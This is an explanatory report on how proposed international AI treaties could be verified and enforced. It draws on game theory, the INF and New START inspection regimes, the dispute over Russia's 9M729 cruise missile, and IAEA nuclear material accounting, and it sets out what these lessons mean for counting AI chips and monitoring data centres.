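# Verification and Trust-Building in Proposed International AI Treaties

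## What an AI treaty must verify and why parties must trust its enforcement

Most current proposals for an international AI treaty would commit states to a shared limit on how they develop or use the most advanced AI systems. The limit could be a cap on the computation used to develop a new model, a duty to test models before release, or a halt to some line of research. Interest in such limits grew during 2026, including among AI developers. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

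Suppose the United States and China would each accept a limit if the other kept to it. If the United States slows its companies while Chinese developers continue in secret, it gives up a lead in a technology it regards as decisive. China has the same worry about the United States. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for either side only when it is confident enough that the other is holding back too.

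Game theorists have two standard models of this situation, with different remedies. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, so each needs only assurance that the other will turn up. Babic and Wong (2026) think the US-China competition over AI resembles a stag hunt more than a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Assurance that the other will cooperate therefore doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, work from the prisoner's dilemma and conclude that rivals need verification, enforcement and the expectation of dealing with each other again. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance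 (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Even if they are right, neither state can see whether the other has made that choice. The prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption for treaty drafters, because terms that deter a state tempted to cheat will also satisfy one that only wants reassurance.

No existing AI agreement contains a verified limit on advanced AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention has none. The US-China dialogue that came out of the May 2026 Beijing summit, described in the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is a forum for talks.

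### How frontier AI is made, and what outsiders can see

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer trains a model by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data and on the tasks the developer cares about. The finished weights are a computer file. Running that file to answer a question, write code or steer an agent is called inference. Training and inference both use AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power and cooling.

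A foreign government can see chips far more easily than training data, algorithms or weights, because chips are physical objects and the others are information that anyone with access can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that many proposals start from chips because frontier AI needs them in huge numbers, inspectors can count them, governments can withhold them, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

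Large AI operations are also easier to verify because they need visible buildings and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI work as "large-scale" when it takes thousands of high-end chips several months. Much smaller operations can still matter. When Harack and colleagues wrote, creating the largest models took tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone could modify a published model and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars. A treaty is therefore more likely to succeed at checking who creates large models than at checking everyone who later uses them.

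A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are computing. The same machines can run a chatbot one month and train a forbidden model the next. If a treaty caps FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, outsiders cannot directly observe the quantity it limits. Examining the finished model would not settle the matter either because, in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's judgement, current methods for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party.

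A given violation also becomes easier every year, as chips improve, factories make more of them, and better algorithms get more out of each one. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could enforce a fixed limit on computation or capability indefinitely. They give verification the more modest job of monitoring the frontier so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

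### The vocabulary of checking

Verification means gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping a commitment and judging compliance from that evidence. It usually starts with a declaration, the party's own formal report of its facilities, equipment or activities. Verifiers then check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it lists everything it should. Completeness is harder to verify. A state that declares twelve data centres can show inspectors all of them, but it has no comparable way to show that it has no others.

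For AI, Baker and colleagues turn correctness and completeness into four checks:

- The declared computing work really happened as described.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large jobs on the side.
- No large undeclared data centres exist.

A rational party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these four checks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it, however good the other three are.

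States can gather some of the evidence without anyone's permission through national technical means, which are their own remote intelligence tools, such as satellites and signals interception. On-site inspections require the host's permission to admit foreign or international inspectors. Routine inspections cover declared sites, while challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspected sites, usually at another party's request. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and information exchanges, are weaker because they reduce suspicion without proving compliance. Some national rules already include self-reporting by AI developers, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that it does not replace outside scrutiny.

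Verification addresses whether a party broke the rule. Somebody must also have the authority to declare a violation, and the parties must know what happens next. The nuclear field divides these jobs between institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and, as Baker and colleagues note, refers apparent violations to states for action, mainly through the UN Security Council. For AI, Baker and colleagues list responses ranging from ceasing to comply oneself, through sanctions and export controls, to cyber or military attack. When the evidence is unclear, they suggest smaller, escalating steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the data centre in question, or a partial penalty.

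Blame is harder to assign with AI because a private company might break the rule without its government's knowledge. One remedy in the same report is to require governments to disclose violations on their own territory. A government that kept quiet about one would then look complicit.

### When cheating pays

A small calculation shows how detection and punishment work together. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let G be what a party gains by cheating without punishment, and L what it loses if the others punish it. Let p be the chance that they detect the cheating and q the chance that detection leads to punishment. A party that cheats gets away with it with probability 1 − pq, so its expected gain is (1 − pq)G − pqL. Cheating fails to pay when that figure is below zero, which happens when

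pq > G / (G + L).

With G = 4 and L = 6, the right-hand side is 0.4. Inspectors then need a better than 40 per cent chance of catching a violation if punishment is certain to follow detection, and better than 80 per cent if it follows only half the time. If q drops below 0.4, even inspectors who catch every violation would not be enough.

Sceptics of arms control worry about low values of q. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, charges that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The charge is sweeping, given how long and varied the history is. But a rival who believed it would assume a low q, and deterrence depends on what the rival believes.

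So far the example has assumed that a compliant party is never punished. Suppose instead that the treaty is worth 5 to a party that keeps it, and that the others sometimes punish a compliant party by mistake or in bad faith, causing the same loss L = 6. The table compares keeping the treaty with cheating, and holds a cheat's total chance of punishment at pq.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance that punishment follows (q) | Chance of wrongful punishment | Value of complying | Value of cheating |
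|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 4 |

In the top row, compliance has a higher expected payoff than cheating, 5 against 4. The bottom row has the same inspectors and the same certain punishment, but a compliant party now has a 20 per cent risk of being penalised anyway. That risk reduces its expected payoff by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, to 3.8, which is less than it would get by cheating. To restore the incentive to comply, pq would have to rise above 0.52.

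Parties must trust the treaty body to respond to proven violations when they accuse others, and not to act on false charges when they are accused. A treaty body that punishes on thin evidence can do as much harm as one that never punishes. More sensitive detectors don't fully solve this problem if they also raise more false alarms.

The size of the gain from cheating also matters. Some people expect that the first state to build a superintelligent system will gain a permanent advantage. If G were 54 instead of 4, with L still at 6, pq would have to exceed 0.9. A treaty can respond with heavier penalties, or it can aim to catch violations before the cheater has collected much of the gain. Harack and colleagues argue that even impatient rivals can sustain cooperation if each can spot and answer a defection quickly.

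### Why inspection can be dangerous to the inspected

States could make cheating on a treaty easier to detect by giving inspectors more access, but mostly they don't. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they refuse because inspectors would see more than the treaty needs them to see, and a rival could use the extra information. Military spending consumed about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and rivals could in principle agree on the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is fear of secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by giving inspectors enough access.

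In their model, state B may arm and state A watches. In each period B can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring a new weapon. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once; if it fails, A notices the attempt with probability τ. B keeps a deal when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here S is the value that the deal saves the two sides, and so the most that A can offer B for good behaviour. W is B's position once it has the weapon, V is its position if the deal collapses, and δ is a discount on future payoffs. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left side, much as a higher p does in the example above.

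Sometimes A's own intelligence services make τ high enough that no inspectors are needed. Otherwise B has to open up, which also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to convince A, but not so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

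If openness carried no danger, a deal would be available in the model however strong the temptation to cheat, even in the case of G = 54. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's cheating instantly and could respond as effectively as it would have without a deal, so signing would not leave A worse off. This assumes that keeping the deal has not slowed A's response. A state that had broken up its research teams and mothballed its chips could find itself further behind than if it had never signed.

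Iraq is the most vivid of the historical cases. By 1996 the Iraqi government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where Saddam Hussein lived. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The United States mostly interpreted the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and invaded in 2003.

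That history should make AI negotiators cautious. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a presumptive violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. Without such a rule, a state could hide a violation by refusing to cooperate. But a state may also refuse in order to protect an unrelated secret, and the rule would then lead to the wrongful punishments in the table's last row.

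Between the world wars, the same trade-off determined which weapons the great powers limited. The Washington and London naval treaties capped large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build, usually in plain sight, and spies could count them. The powers did not agree to similar limits on aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded later, after satellites let each side see more for itself.

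Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused, and they chose the cases for variety, not at random. The Iraqi recordings are strong evidence because they show the motive at work. Other factors also matter. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control between adversaries.

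### From battleships to data centres

A large data centre, like a battleship, is expensive and hard to disguise, so a limit on how many a country builds would depend less on inspectors. The computation inside is harder to check because, as with an aircraft factory, the same facility can serve civilian or military purposes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe how states want to curb costly military competition without losing the valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Rules on data-centre computation face this dilemma. Harack and colleagues judge such rules unverifiable with today's arrangements, but probably verifiable after a few years of serious work.

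The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets a site holds. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspection is safer at sites owned by civilian firms that play no part in national security. Many AI data centres would meet those conditions for now. Harack and colleagues plan for a harder case, in which armies and intelligence agencies also rely on AI for secret work, and they advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

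Inspections can expose commercial secrets even in a purely civilian building. The arms-control analogy understates this risk, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would leave with the capability itself, while one who learned the layout of a missile factory would not leave with the missiles. The risk depends on what is disclosed. Baker and colleagues point out that declaring who owns which data centres reveals much less than declaring what the chips are doing, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Negotiators could start with ownership and leave usage for later.

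Coe and Vaynman name conditions that would ease the trade-off, and each has a counterpart in AI. One is a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state has complied, although the CIA's infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows why a state might not trust such a monitor. Confidential computing, a hardware feature of recent AI chips, might do part of the monitor's job because it lets two parties run an agreed test on a model and reveals only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that the feature is probably not secure against every state-level attacker. The board also reports that expert estimates for stronger hardware that could verify claims between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, says that the available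 mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries need further research and testing.

Better remote sensing would also help, mostly with finding buildings. More open societies would help too, since they are easier to monitor from outside. In the Cold War, the United States was the more open side and pressed for inspections, while the Soviet Union resisted. China is the more closed society today, so the same dispute could easily recur. AI complicates this because the country with the better models also has more to lose by letting a rival's inspectors near them.

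## Missile treaties: rivals inspecting each other

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree how many inspections to allow. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

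A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle how many inspections were needed. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. Better seismology would improve both figures. But seismologists could not calculate whether a 27 per cent risk of exposure was enough to deter Moscow, or how many foreign inspectors Moscow could safely admit.

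Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also point to a real evasion technique. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but estimates of how well this works depend on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and leaks. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheating state. Supporters stressed how hard the technique was and what a state risked if it failed.

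The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's borders. It did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. Detection later improved greatly. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that today's international network of 300 sensor stations has had no known major failures. Yet the 1996 treaty it supports, which bans all nuclear tests, has still not entered into force.

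### The INF Treaty: declare, destroy, inspect

Soviet policy on inspections changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, which fits Vaynman's argument that a new leader can make arms control possible. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive on-site inspection in principle. In December 1987, Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because, once the deadline for eliminating the missiles has passed, an inspector who finds one has found a violation without needing to know how many others exist.

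Verification started with each side declaring its missiles. The treaty's data annex, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, lists them base by base, with coordinates, including nine Soviet SS-20s at Postavy and forty American Pershing IIs at Schwäbisch Gmünd in West Germany. Each side had to update its figures every six months, give 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles, and report any transfer between sites within 48 hours of completing it. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, inspectors toured the declared bases and support sites to check the lists against what was there.

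Each side then destroyed its missiles in front of the other's inspectors, who checked the number and type against the advance notice and watched each step of the agreed procedure. During the first six months, each side could also dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, finishing on time according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. They did not have to destroy the nuclear warheads, which they could adapt for other weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

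Short-notice inspections guarded against a return of the missiles. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Once the inspectors named a site, the host had one hour to stop treaty-limited equipment from leaving and nine hours to get the inspectors there. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item, but could only measure smaller ones from the outside.

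These visits covered only sites that the host had declared. An inspector who suspected that a missile was hidden somewhere else had no right to go there, so each government relied on its own satellites and spies to check that the other's declarations were complete.

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The hardest verification problem was distinguishing the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. A plant at Votkinsk, a closed city west of the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. American officials worried about SS-20s leaving the plant in SS-25 canisters, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the US inspection agency's history, available from the Federation of American Scientists. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest differences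 were inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

The negotiators agreed to station up to 30 American inspectors outside the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union had to fence the site and send all large vehicles out through one gate, with one road and one railway line. Sensors monitored up to two other exits. The inspectors' powers depended on what arrived at the gate.

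| What arrived at the gate | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| A vehicle too small or too light to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| A larger vehicle that the Soviets declared free of such missiles | Look inside, and require proof that any large wrapped object was not a banned missile |
| A vehicle that the Soviets declared to contain a missile | Weigh and measure the canister and scan its contents; eight times a year, have one end opened and look in |

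Inspectors could not enter the plant, take a missile out of its canister or put measuring equipment inside one. They could patrol the fence, but they learned almost nothing about how the Soviet Union built its missiles.

Eight random openings a year were more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a single smuggled missile. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year (an invented number), including one SS-20, inspectors would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding it, but one extra SS-20 would have been of little military use. If ten of the 80 had been SS-20s, inspectors would have had a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. The scanner was meant to close the remaining gap by checking every missile.

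The Soviet Union wanted equal treatment, but the United States had no plant like Votkinsk, so it offered a factory at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, Soviet inspectors there watched 400 to 500 vehicles come and go each week and measured any cargo that might be a Pershing first stage with a tape and rod. The inspections at Magna probably did more to make the inspections at Votkinsk politically acceptable than to verify compliance.

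A dispute over the scanner, an X-ray system called CargoScan, almost broke the arrangement in March 1990. Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures, operating rules and magnetic tape storage. When the Americans insisted on using it, the Soviets moved out three railcars carrying missiles without letting them be scanned. The American commander photographed the first, had its canister opened and declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant, the Americans changed some procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history. The inspectors knew at once that the Soviets had refused a scan, and both governments wanted the treaty to survive.

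### Tags, test flights and warhead counts

START I, signed in July 1991, extended inspection to the long-range weapons central to both arsenals. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, so inspectors had to count weapons as well as check that banned ones were absent. The inspection annex, *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* (Federation of American Scientists), gave them the right to confirm that a site held the declared items and no others. American inspectors also stayed at Votkinsk under the treaty until it expired in December 2009.

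New START replaced it in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on total launchers guarded against breakout by preventing either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly bring into service.

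START I and New START both combined several sources of information about each side's arsenal. Regular data exchanges gave totals for each base, and notifications reported changes between exchanges. Unique identifiers, which START I required on mobile missiles and New START required on every long-range missile and heavy bomber, linked each weapon to an entry in the database. An inspector could read the number on a missile and check whether that missile was supposed to be at that base. A missile with no entry would be evidence of a violation, and the host could not get one missile counted twice by showing it at two bases.

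New START allowed 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where the inspectors picked a missile and the host removed its nose cone. The inspectors then counted the warheads, which the host could keep covered to hide their design. The other eight inspections were for non-deployed weapons. New START ended the permanent monitoring of the missile plant at Votkinsk. Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant, so that the United States could look for it by satellite.

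Telemetry is the measurement data that a missile transmits during a test flight. A rival that receives it can work out how the missile performs and how many warheads it is built to release. START I generally banned encryption of these signals and required each side to hand over the recordings. New START required only an exchange of data on up to five launches a year, because its limits no longer depended on how much weight a missile could carry.

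Satellites supported all of this, and the treaties protected them. Under the INF Treaty, neither side could interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or use concealment that impeded verification, apart from normal shelters and cover at its bases. START I and New START contained similar promises. For its first three years at most, the INF Treaty also let either side ask the other, six times a year, to open the roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles, move the missiles into the open within six hours and leave them on display for satellites.

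### The violation that everyone could discuss and nobody could fix

According to Baker, the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START had no known major detection failures, though a successfully hidden violation would not appear in the record. Still, the treaties' worst troubles came after one side had noticed a problem.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the INF Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States gave Russia the Russian designation of the launcher, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty. According to the report's 2017 edition, meetings during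 the Obama administration made little progress, and by February 2017 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile.

Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised its tests of the 9M729 cruise missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher, to a range well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher, to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal until American analysts worked out that both involved the same missile. Inspectors could not check, because the right to short-notice inspections had expired in 2001.

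Either side could take such disputes to the treaty's Special Verification Commission, but the commission had no judge and could not order a remedy. The only other response the treaty provided was withdrawal on six months' notice. The United States announced in February 2019 that it would leave and did so that August, as recorded in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Donald Trump had also complained that China, which never joined, was free to build such missiles, so the withdrawal was not purely a punishment for cheating. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a p high enough to catch Russia and a q too low to stop it.

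Both sides paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, accusing the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and calling it absurd to let Americans inspect them. This is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, that inspections can help an adversary attack, although Moscow also had an interest in pressuring Washington over the war. The United States declared Russia in violation and withheld its own notifications and telemetry in response, but inspections did not resume.

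The loss of access made American judgements less precise, because satellite images can be used to count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. The State Department later concluded that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. It also had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

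### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The day after the treaty expired, a US under secretary of state told a conference in Geneva that a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, RFE/RL reported. A week later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

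Those six months produced little. In August an unnamed source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (Dave DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first.

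Only a conditional political promise survives, and nobody can inspect whether it is kept. The first change would probably be extra warheads on existing missiles, which is the change satellites are worst at detecting. Analysts quoted in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* expect that each side could add hundreds within a few years. According to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva said in July that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase but had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads quickly. The treaties' ban on obstructing satellites has also lapsed, so either side could now hide more without breaking a promise.

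### Chips are like missiles, models are not

Inspectors could count AI chips much as they counted missiles. One draft treaty on superintelligence proposes a chip register, which could serve the same purpose as New START's identifiers, since any unlisted chip an inspector found would be a possible violation. The closest match for the missile factory at Votkinsk may be the chip factory rather than the data centre. Inspectors at its exits could count the finished chips without seeing how the company makes them.

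The Votkinsk system relied on a physical difference between legal and illegal missiles. Inspectors at a data centre could watch for chips arriving or leaving, but a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. They would therefore need evidence about the computation itself, which can expose far more than the length of a rocket stage does.

A finished model doesn't have to leave by rail either, because its weights can be sent through a fibre-optic cable or carried out on a portable drive. Inspectors can verify the destruction of chips by watching it, much as they did with missiles, but a developer who deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. An AI treaty would also need a way to find undeclared sites, a task the INF Treaty left to national intelligence services.

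Baker is fairly optimistic and argues that enough preparation could reduce the main difficulties of checking chips to a level that nuclear negotiators managed. The preparations are developing a secure way to inspect hardware without revealing private data and starting with a limited system that governments can expand. The United States and the Soviet Union expanded their system this way, accepting inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. That sequence is encouraging, but it depended on years of experience with weapons whose basic design changed slowly.

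Daley is more worried that the problems will make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which increases doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of spying. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The Soviet complaint about CargoScan's tapes was an early version of this demand, and engineers could address it because the scanner had one narrow job. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for a large AI data centre facing a hostile intelligence service.

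Speed may be the larger difference. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it with the 9M729, and by then Russia had deployed the missile. A developer can train a frontier model in months and copy it in much less time. Daley therefore wants inspectors to monitor training runs in progress, and wants the parties to agree on penalties in advance, starting with closer inspection or a suspension of market access. The INF Treaty had no such penalties and provided only for talks and withdrawal.

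## Nuclear safeguards: international inspectors and material accounting

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, gave inspection to an international agency rather than to rival states. It recognised five states as having nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state that joined promised never to make any. In return, the treaty offered those states access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

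The states without weapons also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states had no such duty. This looked unfair commercially as well as militarily, because inspections took up plant operators' time and might expose their designs. According to Baker, the nuclear-weapon states eased that complaint by volunteering their civilian plants for inspection. Under these voluntary offers, the agency chooses sites from a list that the host supplies. Nuclear Engineering International reports that India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept checks only on particular items.

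### From declaration to inspection

A state begins by declaring its nuclear facilities and the uranium and plutonium in each. It must also give the agency design information, such as floor plans and the route material takes through a plant, starting when it decides to build. Inspectors compare the plans with the building during construction and afterwards, sometimes using instruments that can detect hidden underground rooms.

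Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts and inspectors check them. The inspectors count and weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to laboratories. Quick, rough measurements of many containers can reveal whether someone has emptied a few of them. Inspectors also measure a random sample more precisely to detect whether someone has taken a little from many containers.

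Seals and cameras reduce the need to remeasure material that stays in place. If the seal is intact and the footage shows that nobody approached the material, inspectors can still rely on the last measurement. The agency also protects the cameras against tampering, because the host controls the building.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might hide that it has diverted nuclear material from its own stocks. It could falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are visiting. Random and short-notice visits make such borrowing harder. The agency's safeguards work cost about $150 million in 2022, according to Baker.

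### When eight kilograms go missing

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors check whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For objects that stay whole, such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount found should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. Plants that dissolve nuclear material or turn it into powder almost never get exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

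A hypothetical plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and measures 56 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 50 + 800 − 790 − 56 = 4 kg. This is half of the 8 kg that the agency calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

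The missing 4 kg may never have existed. The glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent for this kind of plant. For the 800 kg that passed through, that is a standard deviation of 8 kg, so measurement error alone could easily explain a 4 kg gap.

Suppose that the operator removed 8 kg. If inspectors tolerate a false alarm in one honest year out of 20, they must set the alarm threshold at about 13 kg, and the theft would trigger it only 26 per cent of the time. The operator would have to take about 26 kg, more than three significant quantities, for the chance of detection to reach 95 per cent. At a plant handling 100 kg a year, the standard deviation would be 1 kg and the same 8 kg theft would be obvious. Accounting alone therefore works worst at the largest plants, where inspectors depend more on seals, cameras and other monitoring.

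Balancing the material accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The measurement error on each month's 67 kg would be about 0.7 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would stand out. An operator who took 0.7 kg a month could still avoid detection in any one month, because the loss would be no larger than the error. Adding the monthly results together can reveal such a slow theft, unless the same error recurs every month, as with a scale that always reads low.

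How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The table combines the glossary's figures with the agency's usual inspection intervals of one, three and twelve months.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
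| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the top row, a state could finish the components before the agency's detection deadline. The estimate assumes the state has already built and tested everything it needs for the conversion, but leaves out transport and final assembly. Baker reports that critics consider the significant quantities too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight, and the timing goals out of date now that enrichment is faster. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared plant.

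### Iraq and the buildings next door

Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the standard NPT inspection agreement. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities instead. This fits the earlier argument that a cheat will look for the weakest check, which in this system was the check for completeness.

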